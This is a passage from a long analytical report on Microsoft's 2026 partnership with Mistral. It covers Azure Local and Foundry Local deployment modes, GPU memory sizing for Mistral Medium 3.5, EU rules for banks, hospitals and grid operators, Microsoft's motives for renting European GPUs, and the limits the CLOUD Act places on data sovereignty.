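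Microsoft is not known to sell Large 4 in Foundry or Copilot Studio. Mistral launched the Large 4 preview on its own service, whereas Large 3 was on Microsoft's platform from the start. Mistral also promised a European version that it would run without other digital service providers, which would exclude Azure.

A company can still download the weights and run them on GPUs it rents from Microsoft. It would then have to manage the model itself and check that the licence allows this use.

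### When a weaker model is the better choice

Document reading is the clearest case for using a specialised model. A company with millions of similar invoices can test OCR 4's accuracy on its own files, and it gains nothing by paying for a model that can also do advanced mathematics. The same applies to sorting customer messages or translating routine documents, if the cheaper model passes the company's tests.

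Medium 3.5 also suits companies that want to adapt a model. An insurer could train it further on past claims so that it learns the company's own categories. Some suppliers of closed models offer similar training, but they usually keep the resulting weights.

The gap to the strongest models matters more when a model works as an agent on long tasks, because one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. If errors are independent and the model never corrects itself, a model that completes each step correctly 95% of the time has a 36% chance of finishing 20 steps without an error. At 99% per step, the chance rises to 82%.

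Microsoft seems to intend a modest role for Medium 3.5. Copilot Studio lists the model as "General", a category for everyday chat and simple actions, although Mistral says it built the model for long tasks. Claude Opus is in the "Deep" category, which is for difficult work with many steps.

The price per request can also be misleading. Suppose, using hypothetical prices, that Large 4 cost $1 per coding task and Mythos 5.1 cost $2, and that they succeeded as often as they do on Terminal-Bench. Over 100 tasks, Large 4 would save $100 but fail about 20 more times. If repairing each failure took more than $5 worth of an engineer's time, Mythos 5.1 would cost less overall.

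## Running the models in the cloud, on site and offline

Customers can run Mistral's models in Azure's public cloud, or on their own hardware with or without a connection to Azure. All three options are part of Microsoft's Sovereign Cloud, which Microsoft launched in June 2025 as European worries about dependence on American cloud companies grew. The public part adds controls to ordinary Azure. The private part consists of Azure Local and the programs that run on it, including Foundry Local for AI models.

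| | Public cloud | Connected Azure Local | Disconnected Azure Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the machines | Microsoft | The customer | The customer |
| Where the model processes data | An Azure data centre | On site | On site |
| Where the management software runs | Azure | Azure | On site |
| Where logs go | Azure | Model logs can stay on site; management data goes to Azure | On site, unless the customer exports them |
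| Who holds the encryption keys | Microsoft or the customer | The customer | The customer |
| How updates arrive | Microsoft installs them | Over the connection to Azure | The customer imports them |

### In the public cloud

Suppose an employee asks Medium 3.5 to summarise a contract. The employee's application sends the contract and the request over an encrypted connection to the company's address in Foundry. Azure checks the application's credentials and passes the request to a server that has the model in memory. The server generates and returns the summary, and Azure counts the tokens for the bill.

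Microsoft maintains the servers and updates their software, and its engineers sometimes log in remotely to fix faults. Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud*, reported in October that Microsoft was rolling out Data Guardian, a tool that lets a European partner oversee these logins. It covers customers in the EU and in the European Free Trade Association, which includes Norway and Switzerland. A second tool, Production Touch Ledger, records the access in a log that nobody can alter without detection. Customers can also use their own hardware to store the master key that protects their data.

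Holding the encryption key mainly protects a customer's stored data. A model cannot summarise an encrypted contract, so the server has to decrypt the text to process it. During that time the customer relies on Microsoft's access controls, which do not determine what an American court could order Microsoft to do.

### On site with a connection to Azure

In connected mode, the customer keeps the servers in its own building, but the control plane, the software administrators use to set up and monitor the system, stays in an Azure region (Phillips, 2026, *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models*). Administrators install Foundry Local through Azure Arc, Microsoft's service for managing machines outside its own data centres. Foundry Local runs on Kubernetes, software that starts programs and spreads them across a group of servers.

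The employee's contract now travels only across the company's network. Microsoft's *What is Foundry Local on Azure Local?* describes how the servers handle the request:

1. The application sends the request over an encrypted connection to an entry point on the servers.
2. It identifies itself with an API key, which works like a long password, or with a token from Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service.
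3. The servers pass the request to one of two inference engines. ONNX-GenAI works on CPUs or GPUs, while vLLM needs GPUs and suits large numbers of requests.
4. The model writes the summary, and the servers return it to the application.

A model running on site can summarize a contract without the contract or the summary leaving the building. Azure still receives management data, such as which machines the customer has registered. During the preview, Microsoft offered the Foundry Local extension in EU regions only in Ireland and the Netherlands, so a French hospital would have managed its system through another country.

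If the connection fails, the model can keep working because its weights are on the customer's servers. But employees who sign in with Entra ID could lose access once their tokens expire, typically after about an hour, because new tokens come from Microsoft's cloud. A company that needs the model during an outage should therefore also set up API keys and rehearse an outage before relying on the system.

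Applications can move between Foundry and Foundry Local fairly easily. Foundry Local accepts OpenAI's widely used request format, so a developer may only have to change the address and credentials. The model's results may still differ if the local copy uses lower numerical precision or a shorter context window.

### With no outside connection

In disconnected mode, the control plane runs on site in a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). A request takes the same route as in connected mode, except that any sign-in check also happens on site.

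Getting this system takes much more work. According to Microsoft's *Acquire disconnected operations for Azure Local*, a customer first needs an Azure subscription and Microsoft's approval. The customer then registers the system in Azure and downloads the control plane, which is over 250 gigabytes, and a tiny file with the licence information. Administrators can carry these files to the site on portable media.

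They also have to bring in Foundry Local. Microsoft's *Deploy Foundry Local as an Azure Arc extension in a disconnected environment* explains that they import a package into a software store on the local network and install everything from there, including the programs that issue security certificates. To let other systems on the company's network reach the model, they must also install and maintain the entry point themselves. Microsoft supplies one called NGINX but plans to replace it in a later release.

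"Disconnected" covers two arrangements. With "limited connectivity", the control plane can connect to Azure for support and easier updates, while traffic from the servers running the workloads stays on the local network. With the "air-gapped" option, nothing connects to Azure, so employees carry in updates and carry out any logs Microsoft needs for support. An organisation whose rules forbid every outside connection must choose the air-gapped option.

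Customers need to plan updates because each release of the control plane works only with particular versions of Azure Local. Microsoft published a compatible pair for almost every month from August 2025 to April 2026. A customer that updates once a year would fall many releases behind, including on security fixes.

Microsoft charges per physical processor core, on an annual contract with monthly payments. Three servers with 64 cores each would count as 192 cores, even if their GPUs did nearly all the AI work.

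Gaynor (2026), in *Disconnected Operations for Azure Local*, called the requirements "burdensome", citing the approval process, the hardware, the limited choice of services and the licensing restrictions. Gaynor recommended that only customers already invested in Azure Local and Azure's management tools consider it. That seems right for a company that only wants to run one Mistral model offline, since it could install vLLM on an ordinary GPU server without Azure Local. It would not have Microsoft's management tools or support.

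### What is ready

Microsoft made disconnected Azure Local generally available in February 2026, but Foundry Local on Azure Local was still in preview when the companies announced their agreement in July. Microsoft's *Accelerate Edge AI Development with Foundry Local* (2026) introduced the preview on 4 June. Customers had to request access, so a hospital that wanted to run Medium 3.5 offline through Foundry Local in July would have had to apply to use the preview.

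This changed on 17 November, when Microsoft (2026) made Foundry Local on Azure Local generally available. Several related features were not finished.

| Feature | Status after the November announcements |
|---|---|
| Running models with Foundry Local, connected or disconnected | Generally available |
| Searching the customer's own documents and citing the sources | Generally available |
| Service for building and coordinating agents | Preview |
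| Guardrails, which check a model's input and output | Preview |
| Switching an existing connected system to disconnected mode | Preview |
| Virtual machines with encrypted memory | Generally available on AMD processors; preview on Intel |
| Nvidia HGX B300 servers | Announced without a date |

The switch to disconnected mode matters to customers who want to use Azure now but be able to cut the connection in a crisis. It lets administrators move management to an on-site control plane without moving data or stopping running programs. Microsoft has not finished the feature, though, so relying on it as the only emergency plan would be risky.

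In the public cloud, Microsoft advertises its own content-safety service alongside Mistral's models. On site, customers choose a guardrail model themselves, according to Microsoft's *Advancing sovereign AI with Foundry Local and Azure Local* (2026), and this second model also needs computing power.

Encrypted memory helps protect a running program from a server's administrators and from other software on the server. Microsoft's announcement covers AMD and Intel processors but does not mention GPUs, which hold the model and the text it is processing. A customer should ask whether the protection extends to GPUs.

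#### Which Mistral models?

The companies wrote in July that customers could use "Mistral models" in all three modes, but did not say which ones work on Azure Local. Microsoft's main documentation for Foundry Local on Azure Local lists no Mistral models. The documentation for Aspire, a Microsoft developer toolkit, lists a version of Mistral 7B for Foundry Local, but this is the separate edition that runs on PCs and other devices.

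Customers can also bring their own models if Foundry Local supports them. This is the most likely way to run Medium 3.5 there, since its weights are public, although large companies need a licence from Mistral. OCR 4 has no public weights, so a bank that wants to use it to read documents offline would have to get the model from Mistral and confirm with Microsoft that Foundry Local can run it.

### How much memory Medium 3.5 needs

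A server has to keep all of a model's parameters in fast memory to answer quickly. The memory they take up is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used for each one. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, Medium 3.5 needs

128 billion × 2 bytes = 256 gigabytes.

The model needs 128 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter and 64 at 4 bits. Storing the parameters less precisely, which is called quantisation, usually reduces accuracy slightly at 8 bits and more at 4, so a customer should test the version it will use.

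The server also needs working memory for each request, about 94 gigabytes if the request fills the whole context window. The table shows how many Nvidia GPUs are enough for the model and one such request, for both the H200 (141 gigabytes of memory) and the cheaper RTX PRO 6000 (96 gigabytes).

| Precision | Model | Model and one full-length request | H200s | RTX PRO 6000s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 256 GB | 350 GB | 3 | 4 |
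| 8 bits | 128 GB | 222 GB | 2 | 3 |
| 4 bits | 64 GB | 158 GB | 2 | 2 |

Inference software usually divides a model evenly among two, four or eight GPUs, so a customer that needs three will normally buy four. Hugging Face's *Model Catalog* supports the rough scale of these figures. The company, which hosts and runs open models, offers a 119-billion-parameter Mistral model on two H200s for $10, presumably per hour. At that price, running it all year would cost about $88,000, which a company can compare with the price of buying a server.

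Two GPUs are enough for a trial but not for a large department. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory. Running Medium 3.5 at 8 bits would leave about 1,000 gigabytes free, enough for ten full-length requests at once or almost 350 requests of 8,000 tokens (roughly 6,000 words) each. The real numbers would be lower because the software also needs some memory, and the GPUs might reach their speed limit before memory runs out.

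Such a server can draw about 10 kilowatts. An organisation that cannot tolerate interruptions needs a second server to use during repairs and updates. In disconnected mode, the organisation also needs capacity for the control plane. Microsoft sells Azure Local through hardware partners, and Lenovo Press (2026) describes one of Lenovo's server lines for running Foundry Local. A buyer should check which GPUs the partner has validated before choosing a configuration.

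Foundry Local can also run models on CPUs, but this is not practical for Medium 3.5. The processor has to read all the model's parameters to generate each token, or 128 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. A server processor that reads 600 gigabytes per second could therefore generate fewer than five tokens per second for a single user. CPUs are better suited to small models that sort messages or extract a few fields.

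At 8 bits, Large 4 would nearly fill the memory of the eight-H200 server, leaving little for handling requests. An HGX B300 server would be much more suitable because it has roughly twice as much memory. Dell, HPE and Lenovo are to offer such servers for Azure Local, but InfoQ's *Microsoft Makes Foundry Local and GitHub Enterprise Local Generally Available* (2026) noted that Microsoft had given no date.

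### A bank under the Digital Operational Resilience Act

The main EU laws for banks, hospitals and power grid operators require them to manage the risks of whichever AI setup they choose, but none requires them to run AI on their own premises.

Since January 2025, banks have had to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers their computer systems and the companies that supply them. A bank must keep a register of its technology contracts and assess whether it depends too heavily on one supplier. If a service supports a critical or important function, such as payments, the contract must give the bank and its supervisors the right to inspect the supplier, and the bank must have a tested plan for leaving the supplier.

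A bank can meet these requirements in the public cloud. In November 2025, the EU's financial supervisors put Microsoft on their first list of critical technology suppliers, so they can examine the company directly. The bank is still responsible for its own contract and for checking where Azure processes its data.

Connected Azure Local would suit a bank that wants to analyse loan files without sending them to a cloud data centre. It also gives the bank a more credible way to keep working during an Azure outage. But it does little to reduce dependence on one supplier, because the bank has moved from one Microsoft product to another. Its register would still list Microsoft, and its exit plan would still have to explain how the bank could replace Azure Local.

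Open weights help with that plan, because the bank could run the same version of Medium 3.5 with another provider if its licence from Mistral allowed this. A copy of the weights alone is not an exit plan, so the bank would also have to practise the move, including the connections to its document store and the controls on what the model can do.

DORA also requires a bank to notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. In disconnected mode, Microsoft cannot monitor for faults remotely, so the bank needs its own staff to find and assess them at any hour.

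### A hospital with patient records

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection. A hospital needs a legal ground for using patient records, such as providing care, and must limit their use to what the purpose requires. Before processing such data on a large scale, it must normally assess the risks to patients in a data protection impact assessment. If Microsoft handles the records on the hospital's behalf, the two also need a contract that limits what Microsoft may do with them.

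Countries can add their own rules. In France, an outside company that hosts patient records for a hospital needs a special certification, which Microsoft has obtained for Azure. A hospital that keeps the records on its own servers does not need it.

Connected Azure Local is probably the best compromise for a hospital that wants to use a model to draft discharge letters. The records stay on site, and doctors can keep using the model if the internet connection fails. Microsoft can still help with updates, which is valuable because few hospitals employ specialists in running large models. Going fully offline would give the hospital's technical staff much more work without making the letters more accurate.

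A hospital that runs the model on site still has to protect patients' privacy. A nurse who has no reason to see a patient's file could ask the model about it, so the hospital has to apply its existing access rules to the documents the model can search. Logs may contain parts of patients' records, which employees should remove before sending the logs to Microsoft for support. If the hospital uses the software to help diagnose or treat patients, EU medical-device law may apply wherever the model runs.

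The main provisions of the European Health Data Space, an EU regulation on access to medical records, apply from March 2029. Researchers and companies will then generally need a permit to reuse records, including to train a model, and will have to work in a secure environment. A hospital's on-site server may not meet those requirements.

### A power-grid operator under NIS2

The NIS2 directive sets cybersecurity duties for essential services, including electricity networks. Each EU country turns it into national law, so the details vary. An operator must control access to its systems, deal with security flaws, prepare backups and assess its suppliers. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For the most serious breaches, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever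 is higher.

A grid operator has the strongest case for disconnected mode, because it may already keep its control systems off the internet. During a blackout that also cut communications, engineers could ask the model to search repair manuals or explain a series of alarms. Microsoft says early customers' priorities for industry and critical infrastructure included predictive maintenance of remote equipment and assistants that combine sensor readings with conversation.

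Isolation blocks attacks over the internet but makes attacks through imported files a more important risk. The operator has to bring in updates, and an infected USB drive can carry malware into the isolated system, as happened with Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Employees therefore need to check every file on a separate machine before importing it. They also have to import security fixes often enough to meet the operator's duties under NIS2.

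The law also requires managers to approve and oversee the security measures, and they cannot pass that duty to Microsoft. They should be especially careful about letting a model act on the grid, because a mistake by a model with permission to open switches could cut power to a town, while a misread alarm wastes an engineer's time.

### Named customers

Neither Microsoft nor Mistral is known to have named a customer that runs a Mistral model on Azure Local. The closest published example is the oil company Chevron. When Microsoft launched the Foundry Local preview in June, Chevron engineer Ed Moore said it "gives us a path" to using AI at offshore platforms and other remote sites. Moore did not mention Mistral or describe a system already in use.

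Proximus Luxembourg, a telecoms and technology company, welcomed disconnected Azure Local in February, but it spoke as a provider to other organisations. Microsoft has also named several users of Foundry Local on PCs, including the PDF software maker Foxit and the Japanese internet company Rakuten. A hospital can learn very little from their experience about running a 128-billion-parameter model on its own servers.

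## Why Microsoft buys from Mistral

In their joint statement, Microsoft and Mistral explain the GPU contract by pointing to growing demand for Microsoft's cloud and to the European Digital Commitments, a set of promises Microsoft made in April 2025. The main reason they give for the wider sale of Mistral's models is that customers want to control their own data and operations. When Mistral summed up the deal a month later, it mentioned only the aim "to increase compute capacity in Europe".

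Microsoft presented Mistral as one option among several and cited capacity and choice as much as sovereignty, according to *Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties. Sovereignty, or Just Optionality?* (Patience, 2026), by an analyst at the research firm Futurum.

Microsoft may be short of computing capacity, or it may want to keep customers who distrust American suppliers, sell more models, or please European governments. All four could be true. But Microsoft could sell Mistral's models without renting its GPUs, so each motive needs to be tested against both the compute contract and the distribution deal.

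### A shortage of capacity

Microsoft has been turning work away, building quickly and renting from anyone who has suitable machines, as one would expect of a company short of capacity.

On 28 October 2026, Hood told investors that customer demand still exceeded supply, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布"炸裂"业绩* (2026), a Chinese report on the results. Azure's quarterly revenue had grown 48% in a year, to $33.17 billion. In July, Hood had said that whenever engineers freed up capacity, Microsoft sold it within the same quarter. The Business Index's *Microsoft's Lost Clients Expose A Global AI Compute Shortage* (2026), a newsletter article, reported that Microsoft had turned away paying customers and lost ground to Amazon. It also reported that Microsoft planned to triple its capacity to more than 38 gigawatts by 2032.

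Microsoft has yet to fulfil $677 billion of signed customer contracts, according to its *FY27 Q1* results. The total is a poor measure of the shortage because it includes ordinary software subscriptions and very large orders from OpenAI. In July the equivalent figure was up 84% on the year before, but only 25% without OpenAI.

Microsoft opened 88 data centres in the year to June 2026 and 24 more in the following quarter. It added a gigawatt of capacity from April to June. At the price Microsoft pays IREN, $2 billion would buy about 41 megawatts from Mistral for five years. Microsoft added that much capacity every four days that spring. The contract can therefore do very little to relieve a worldwide shortage of capacity, but it could help more in Europe, where a new data centre may wait years for electricity.

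#### Waiting for the grid

Ember, an energy think tank, estimated in 2025 that a new data centre in Europe's main hubs waits seven to ten years on average for a grid connection. Microsoft met this problem at Loughton, near London, where it was to be the main customer of a 50-megawatt data centre that Nscale planned to open in early 2027. The plans allowed for expansion to 90 megawatts and 23,040 Nvidia GPUs. In October, Patrizio (2026) reported in *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* that Microsoft had withdrawn after grid officials told Nscale not to expect power until the 2030s.

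The companies that rent sites to Mistral already have two running near Paris and a third under construction in Sweden. By renting from Mistral, Microsoft can use grid connections that other companies applied for years ago.

Loughton also shows the limits of renting, since Nscale was a supplier too. Renting shifts the wait for electricity to the supplier but doesn't shorten it. Microsoft could leave Loughton because it wasn't building there itself, while Nscale still has the site and is looking for other sources of power.

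#### Renting or building

Renting costs more than building in the long run. IREN's five-year contract is worth $9.7 billion, and the equipment costs about $5.8 billion. If the contract price includes electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour, running 200 megawatts for five years adds about $440 million. That leaves about $3.5 billion for the buildings, staff, interest and IREN's profit, and IREN still owns the GPUs at the end. Microsoft can borrow more cheaply than IREN, so it would probably pay less by building, provided it had a site with power and a use for the machines throughout their lives.

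Microsoft may get capacity sooner in return for the extra money, and it can walk away when the contract ends, as it recently did with Oracle. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026) reported that Microsoft had declined to renew a contract and was switching off the capacity it rented. 信報財經新聞's *AI丨微軟據報逐步終止租用甲骨文AI雲端算力* reported that Oracle's machines used an older generation of Nvidia chips and no longer met Microsoft's specifications. Oracle replied that older GPUs were still in demand, and it had said in September that it was renewing four-year-old contracts at 20% above the original price.

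The Mistral contract reflects the same preference. Microsoft told Patience that its commitment follows the production of Vera Rubin systems and is not a fixed multi-year contract. Patience does not say how long Microsoft must pay once the machines are running.

Renting also limits Microsoft's losses if demand falls. Asked in July about the risk of overbuilding, Hood said Microsoft could slow its purchases of CPUs and GPUs, its largest cost. Nadella added that everyone in the industry was reading about 1873, the year a railway boom ended in a financial panic. Under a take-or-pay contract, Microsoft would still have to pay in the first year of weak demand, even for capacity it didn't use. But the contract lasts far less than the 25 years Microsoft expects to use a new data centre.

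#### Microsoft reviews its suppliers

In November 2026, less than four months after the Mistral announcement, reports appeared that Microsoft wanted fewer outside suppliers. 财闻's *微软重估AI算力租赁策略，退出多项高风险数据中心项目* (2026) put Microsoft's commitments to Oracle, CoreWeave, Nscale, Nebius and others at more than $80 billion. 信報財經新聞 reported that Microsoft planned to concentrate on a few important neoclouds and build more itself. According to Scott's *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Compounds Nscale's IPO Troubles* (2026), Microsoft had also turned down an option to more than double its capacity from Nscale in Texas.

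Microsoft refused the GPUs despite a shortage. Hood had said only days earlier that demand exceeded supply, and some of Microsoft's suppliers were late. ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026) described satellite images from 21 October that showed one of IREN's four Texas buildings without backup generators or cooling equipment. About 140 megawatts of the Nebius project in New Jersey could be delayed until 2027. Because of late deliveries, Microsoft cut its forecast for 2026 capital spending by $5 billion, to about $170 billion.

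EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) relayed a CNBC report that Microsoft itself had delayed some of the capacity at IREN to January or February by asking for better networking equipment.

CNBC named six neoclouds that Microsoft uses and reported that Microsoft had not decided which to drop. Mistral was not among the six, but the cuts could still affect it. Mistral offers the newest chips, which Microsoft wants, but it opened its first large site months late. If Microsoft does reduce its list to a few large suppliers, it will find Mistral hard to justify on size alone.

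### Customers who want less dependence on American suppliers

Nadella told investors in July that sovereignty was "increasingly top of mind" for customers. If Microsoft rented the GPUs because of that concern, one would expect European customers to be leaving or threatening to leave, and Microsoft to be offering them Mistral's data centres as a product.

There is plenty of evidence of discontent. In a mid-2025 survey of 241 technology leaders in Western Europe by the research firm Gartner, 61% said geopolitics would make their organisations rely more on local or regional cloud providers, and 53% thought it would restrict their use of global ones. Actual decisions are better evidence than these expectations, because moving a large organisation to another cloud is slow and expensive.

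Several public bodies have made such decisions:

- The German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes off Microsoft's email software in October 2025.
- Denmark's digital ministry began replacing Microsoft Office with the free LibreOffice in the summer of 2025.
- The French city of Lyon announced a similar change that June.
- The International Criminal Court decided to drop Microsoft's office software after its chief prosecutor, who was under US sanctions, reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft said it had not suspended its services to the court.

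All four decisions were mainly about email and office software, so GPUs in Sweden do not help Microsoft win back a city that has stopped using Word.

Governments that want European AI can also deal directly with Mistral. Luxembourg signed a partnership in June 2025 that involved its prime minister and its defence, digitalisation and research ministries, according to Sacra's *Mistral Joins Europe's Sovereign AI Stack*. France's military AI agency, AMIAD, also uses Mistral's tools. This gives Microsoft a good reason to sell Mistral's models, because a customer that uses them through Azure still pays Microsoft for the cloud service, which it may not do if it deals with Mistral directly.

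Even so, many large European organisations are buying more from Microsoft. In July, Microsoft said NHS England was giving its Copilot assistant to 505,000 staff and that the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica had chosen Foundry as the basis for its AI agents. HSBC, a Mistral customer, committed to 200,000 Copilot seats. Microsoft picked these examples, and it does not publish Azure's growth in Europe, so a slowdown there could go unnoticed. But HSBC, which uses both Mistral and Copilot, seems more likely to be spreading its risks than leaving Microsoft.

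This explanation fits the compute contract poorly, because neither company has promised customers that their work will run on Mistral's machines. Customers worried about American control gain little if Azure can move their work between French-owned machines and Microsoft's own.

### A wider choice of models

Microsoft depended heavily on OpenAI in the first years of the AI boom, and both companies have since loosened the relationship. In October 2025 OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, but Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute, as CIO Dive reported. Under terms the two companies revised in April 2026, Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through other clouds.

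Anthropic has become Microsoft's second major source of advanced models. In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity on Azure, and Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. That investment produced a gain of $3.2 billion in the quarter to June 2026.

Microsoft also develops its own MAI models, partly to save money. It says that MAI-Code-1-Flash does the most common tasks in Excel about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at a much lower cost, and that another MAI model cut the GPU costs of a business application by 89%. Both results are Microsoft's own measurements. If they are roughly right, MAI models also ease the capacity shortage, because they need fewer GPUs for the same work.

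Nadella described the aim as a system in which "every model is substitutable". Foundry offers more than 11,000 models and had 100,000 customers by July. The number of customers building with models from several suppliers had grown fivefold since January. Mistral fits easily into such a catalogue. Patience thinks Mistral is particularly strong in financial services and manufacturing, and that a French supplier appeals to public-sector customers.

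#### Demand for open weights

Dastin suggested that the deal might help Microsoft meet rising demand for open models. The size of that demand is unclear. On the July call, a UBS analyst asked how important open and custom models could become in the next year or two, given that many companies might hesitate to use them. Nadella gave no estimate and said companies would use a mix of open and closed weights. As a practical reason for keeping alternatives, he said a company should not be "subject to the refusals of one model".

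Foundry also gives customers less freedom with Mistral's models than the word "open" might suggest. According to Patience, customers can tune the models and connect them to their own documents. They cannot use them for distillation, in which a large model's answers train a smaller one, although Microsoft allows this with its MAI models. Patience notes that Mistral would ultimately decide whether to allow it.

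#### Who pays whom for compute

OpenAI and Anthropic buy compute from Microsoft, which sells their models without renting GPUs from them. Microsoft made a similar arrangement with Mistral in 2024. If it had mainly wanted more models in July 2026, it could have offered Mistral Azure capacity again or extended the existing sales agreement. Both models in the July announcement were already on Microsoft's platforms in June.

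Microsoft's rental of Mistral's machines and the joint sales plan could still be linked privately. For example, Mistral might have agreed to the plan because Microsoft promised to rent the machines. Neither company has described the negotiations, so this is only a possibility.

### Standing with European governments

On 30 April 2025, when relations between the US and Europe were tense, Smith announced the European Digital Commitments in Brussels. They covered the growth of Microsoft's cloud in Europe, its ability to keep running in a political crisis, privacy, cybersecurity and European competitiveness.

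Microsoft's most concrete promise was to increase its European data-centre capacity by 40% over two years and expand in 16 countries. Together with earlier construction, this would more than double its capacity in Europe between 2023 and 2027.

Microsoft also promised that if any government ordered it to suspend or stop its cloud operations in Europe, it would contest the order promptly and by every legal means, including in court. It promised to write this commitment into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. If it lost in court, European partners could keep services running with copies of Microsoft's code stored in Switzerland. A board made up only of European nationals would oversee its European data-centre operations.

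| Promise | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Increase European capacity by 40% | Due in spring 2027; Microsoft's results give only worldwide totals |
| Contest orders to suspend European services | No publicly known order to contest |
| Let European partners take over if Microsoft loses in court | Untested in a real suspension |
| Give customers more control over access to data | Sovereign Cloud launched in June 2025; Data Guardian still rolling out in October 2026 |
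| Help protect Europe from cyberattacks | Free security programme for European governments launched in June 2025 |

A company that promises to contest an order may still obey it if the order is lawful, in which case the arrangement with European partners matters more than the litigation.

#### Does the Mistral contract help Microsoft keep its promises?

The joint statement connects the new GPUs to the commitments, but they will probably contribute little to the growth target. To grow by 40%, Microsoft must add 400 megawatts for every 1,000 it had in Europe in April 2025. If the Mistral contract supplies 41 megawatts, that is about a tenth of the increase needed for just 1,000 megawatts of the original capacity. Borlänge is due to open in 2027, possibly after the two-year period ends, and Microsoft has not said whether rented GPUs count towards the target.

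Mistral's political value is much greater. French governments have treated it as a national champion, and the state has a direct financial interest in it through Bpifrance. Smith, whose job includes relations with governments, presented the deal to the press, while Nadella left the GPUs out of his prepared remarks to investors. This would fit with Microsoft expecting the purchase to impress ministers more than shareholders.

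The contract could bring Microsoft only limited goodwill. The European Commission still placed Azure under the Digital Markets Act in December 2026. And Microsoft already had European suppliers in Nebius and Nscale, so it could say that it rented from European companies even without Mistral.

#### What Amazon and Google offer

Microsoft's main competitors face the same governments and have answered them differently.

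Amazon built a separate cloud, the European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. Amazon plans to invest €7.8 billion in it by 2040. The cloud has its own sign-in and billing systems, and staff who live in the EU run it. Amazon says the cloud could keep operating if it lost contact with the rest of the world, because authorised European staff would have access to a copy of the source code. Amazon operates it through German subsidiaries, but the American parent company still owns them.

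Google relies more on partners. In France, the defence company Thales controls S3NS, which runs a cloud based on Google's technology. In December 2025 S3NS obtained SecNumCloud, a demanding French security qualification that includes protection against non-European laws. Google also sells an air-gapped system that runs its closed Gemini models, so customers can use an advanced model offline without Mistral's open weights.

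Microsoft's counterpart to S3NS is Bleu, a French company owned by Orange and Capgemini that offers Microsoft's cloud services. The public Azure cloud, where Microsoft can use Mistral's GPUs, is less separate from Microsoft than Amazon's sovereign cloud is from Amazon or S3NS is from Google.

None of these offers depends on renting GPUs from a European AI developer. Amazon and Google also sell Mistral's models, so the models alone do not set Microsoft apart. Combining them with Azure Local may appeal to customers who already use Microsoft's management tools, but Microsoft could have offered that without the compute contract.

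### Different motives for the GPUs and the models

Of the four explanations, only the capacity shortage would have been enough by itself for Microsoft to rent GPUs. Microsoft was short of machines before the deal and still is, and it had signed much larger contracts with companies that offered it no important models. Slow grid connections explain why it would look for a supplier in Europe.

Microsoft's desire for good relations with European governments helps explain why it chose Mistral as the supplier. Several neoclouds could have supplied the GPUs, some with more experience, but none had the same political importance in France. The distribution deal also provides some evidence of this motive, because Microsoft can now tell governments that it both sells European models and pays for European infrastructure.

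Almost all the evidence for the other two motives comes from the distribution of models. Customers who want less dependence on American technology can run Mistral's models on their own premises, and customers who want a choice of models can select them in Foundry. Neither group needs Microsoft to rent GPUs from Mistral. That would change if Microsoft let customers reserve Mistral's data centres by name, with contractual limits on who could control them.

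## How much control European customers gain

A French model or a French data centre gives a European customer some control over its AI. How much control depends on the other companies that help deliver the service and on the governments with authority over them. The five main questions are where the data is, who runs the service, whose law can compel disclosure, who can cut off access, and who supplies the chips and software.

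How much control a European customer gains depends on which option it chooses. It can use a Mistral model on Azure, use an ordinary Microsoft service that runs on Mistral's GPUs, or download an open-weight Mistral model and run it on a server with no outside connection.

| | Mistral model on Azure | Microsoft service on Mistral's machines | Open-weight model on a disconnected server |
|---|---|---|---|
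| Where is the data? | In the EU only if the deployment type guarantees it | In Europe during processing; stored copies may be elsewhere | On the customer's premises |
| Who runs the service? | Microsoft | Microsoft runs the service, Mistral the machines | The customer |
| Whose law can compel disclosure? | European and US law | European and US law | The customer's own; US law too if the customer is subject to it |
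| Who can cut off access? | Microsoft, or the US government through Microsoft | Microsoft or Mistral, or the US government through Microsoft | Nobody remotely |
| Who supplies chips and software? | Mainly Nvidia and Microsoft | Nvidia and Microsoft | Usually Nvidia; Microsoft too if the customer uses Azure Local |

The two Microsoft columns are nearly the same. Renting from Mistral adds a European company to the chain without removing the American one.

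### How a US data order reaches a French data centre

An American prosecutor can get a European company's files from Azure without involving the country where they are stored. The prosecutor persuades an American judge that the files probably contain evidence of a crime, then serves the resulting warrant on Microsoft. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, Microsoft must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever in the world the data is stored. The court can also temporarily forbid Microsoft from telling the customer.

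Congress passed the CLOUD Act because of a dispute with Microsoft. In 2013 the company refused to give US prosecutors emails stored on a server in Dublin, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that their warrant did not cover data stored in Ireland. The case was before the Supreme Court when Congress passed the law, and the Court then dismissed the case because the law had settled the question.

Ownership of the machines makes no difference under this test. If Microsoft runs a service on GPUs at Bruyères-le-Châtel and can retrieve a customer's files from it, Microsoft controls those files, even though Mistral owns the GPUs and Eclairion owns the hall. Encryption helps more, because the act does not oblige a provider to decrypt anything. If only the customer holds the key, Microsoft can hand over only encrypted files. The customer can also reduce its exposure by not keeping logs of what employees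 ask the model.

Under the GDPR, a foreign court order alone is not a sufficient reason to send personal data out of the EU. Microsoft could ask the American judge to cancel or narrow the order because it conflicts with the GDPR, but the judge could still enforce it.

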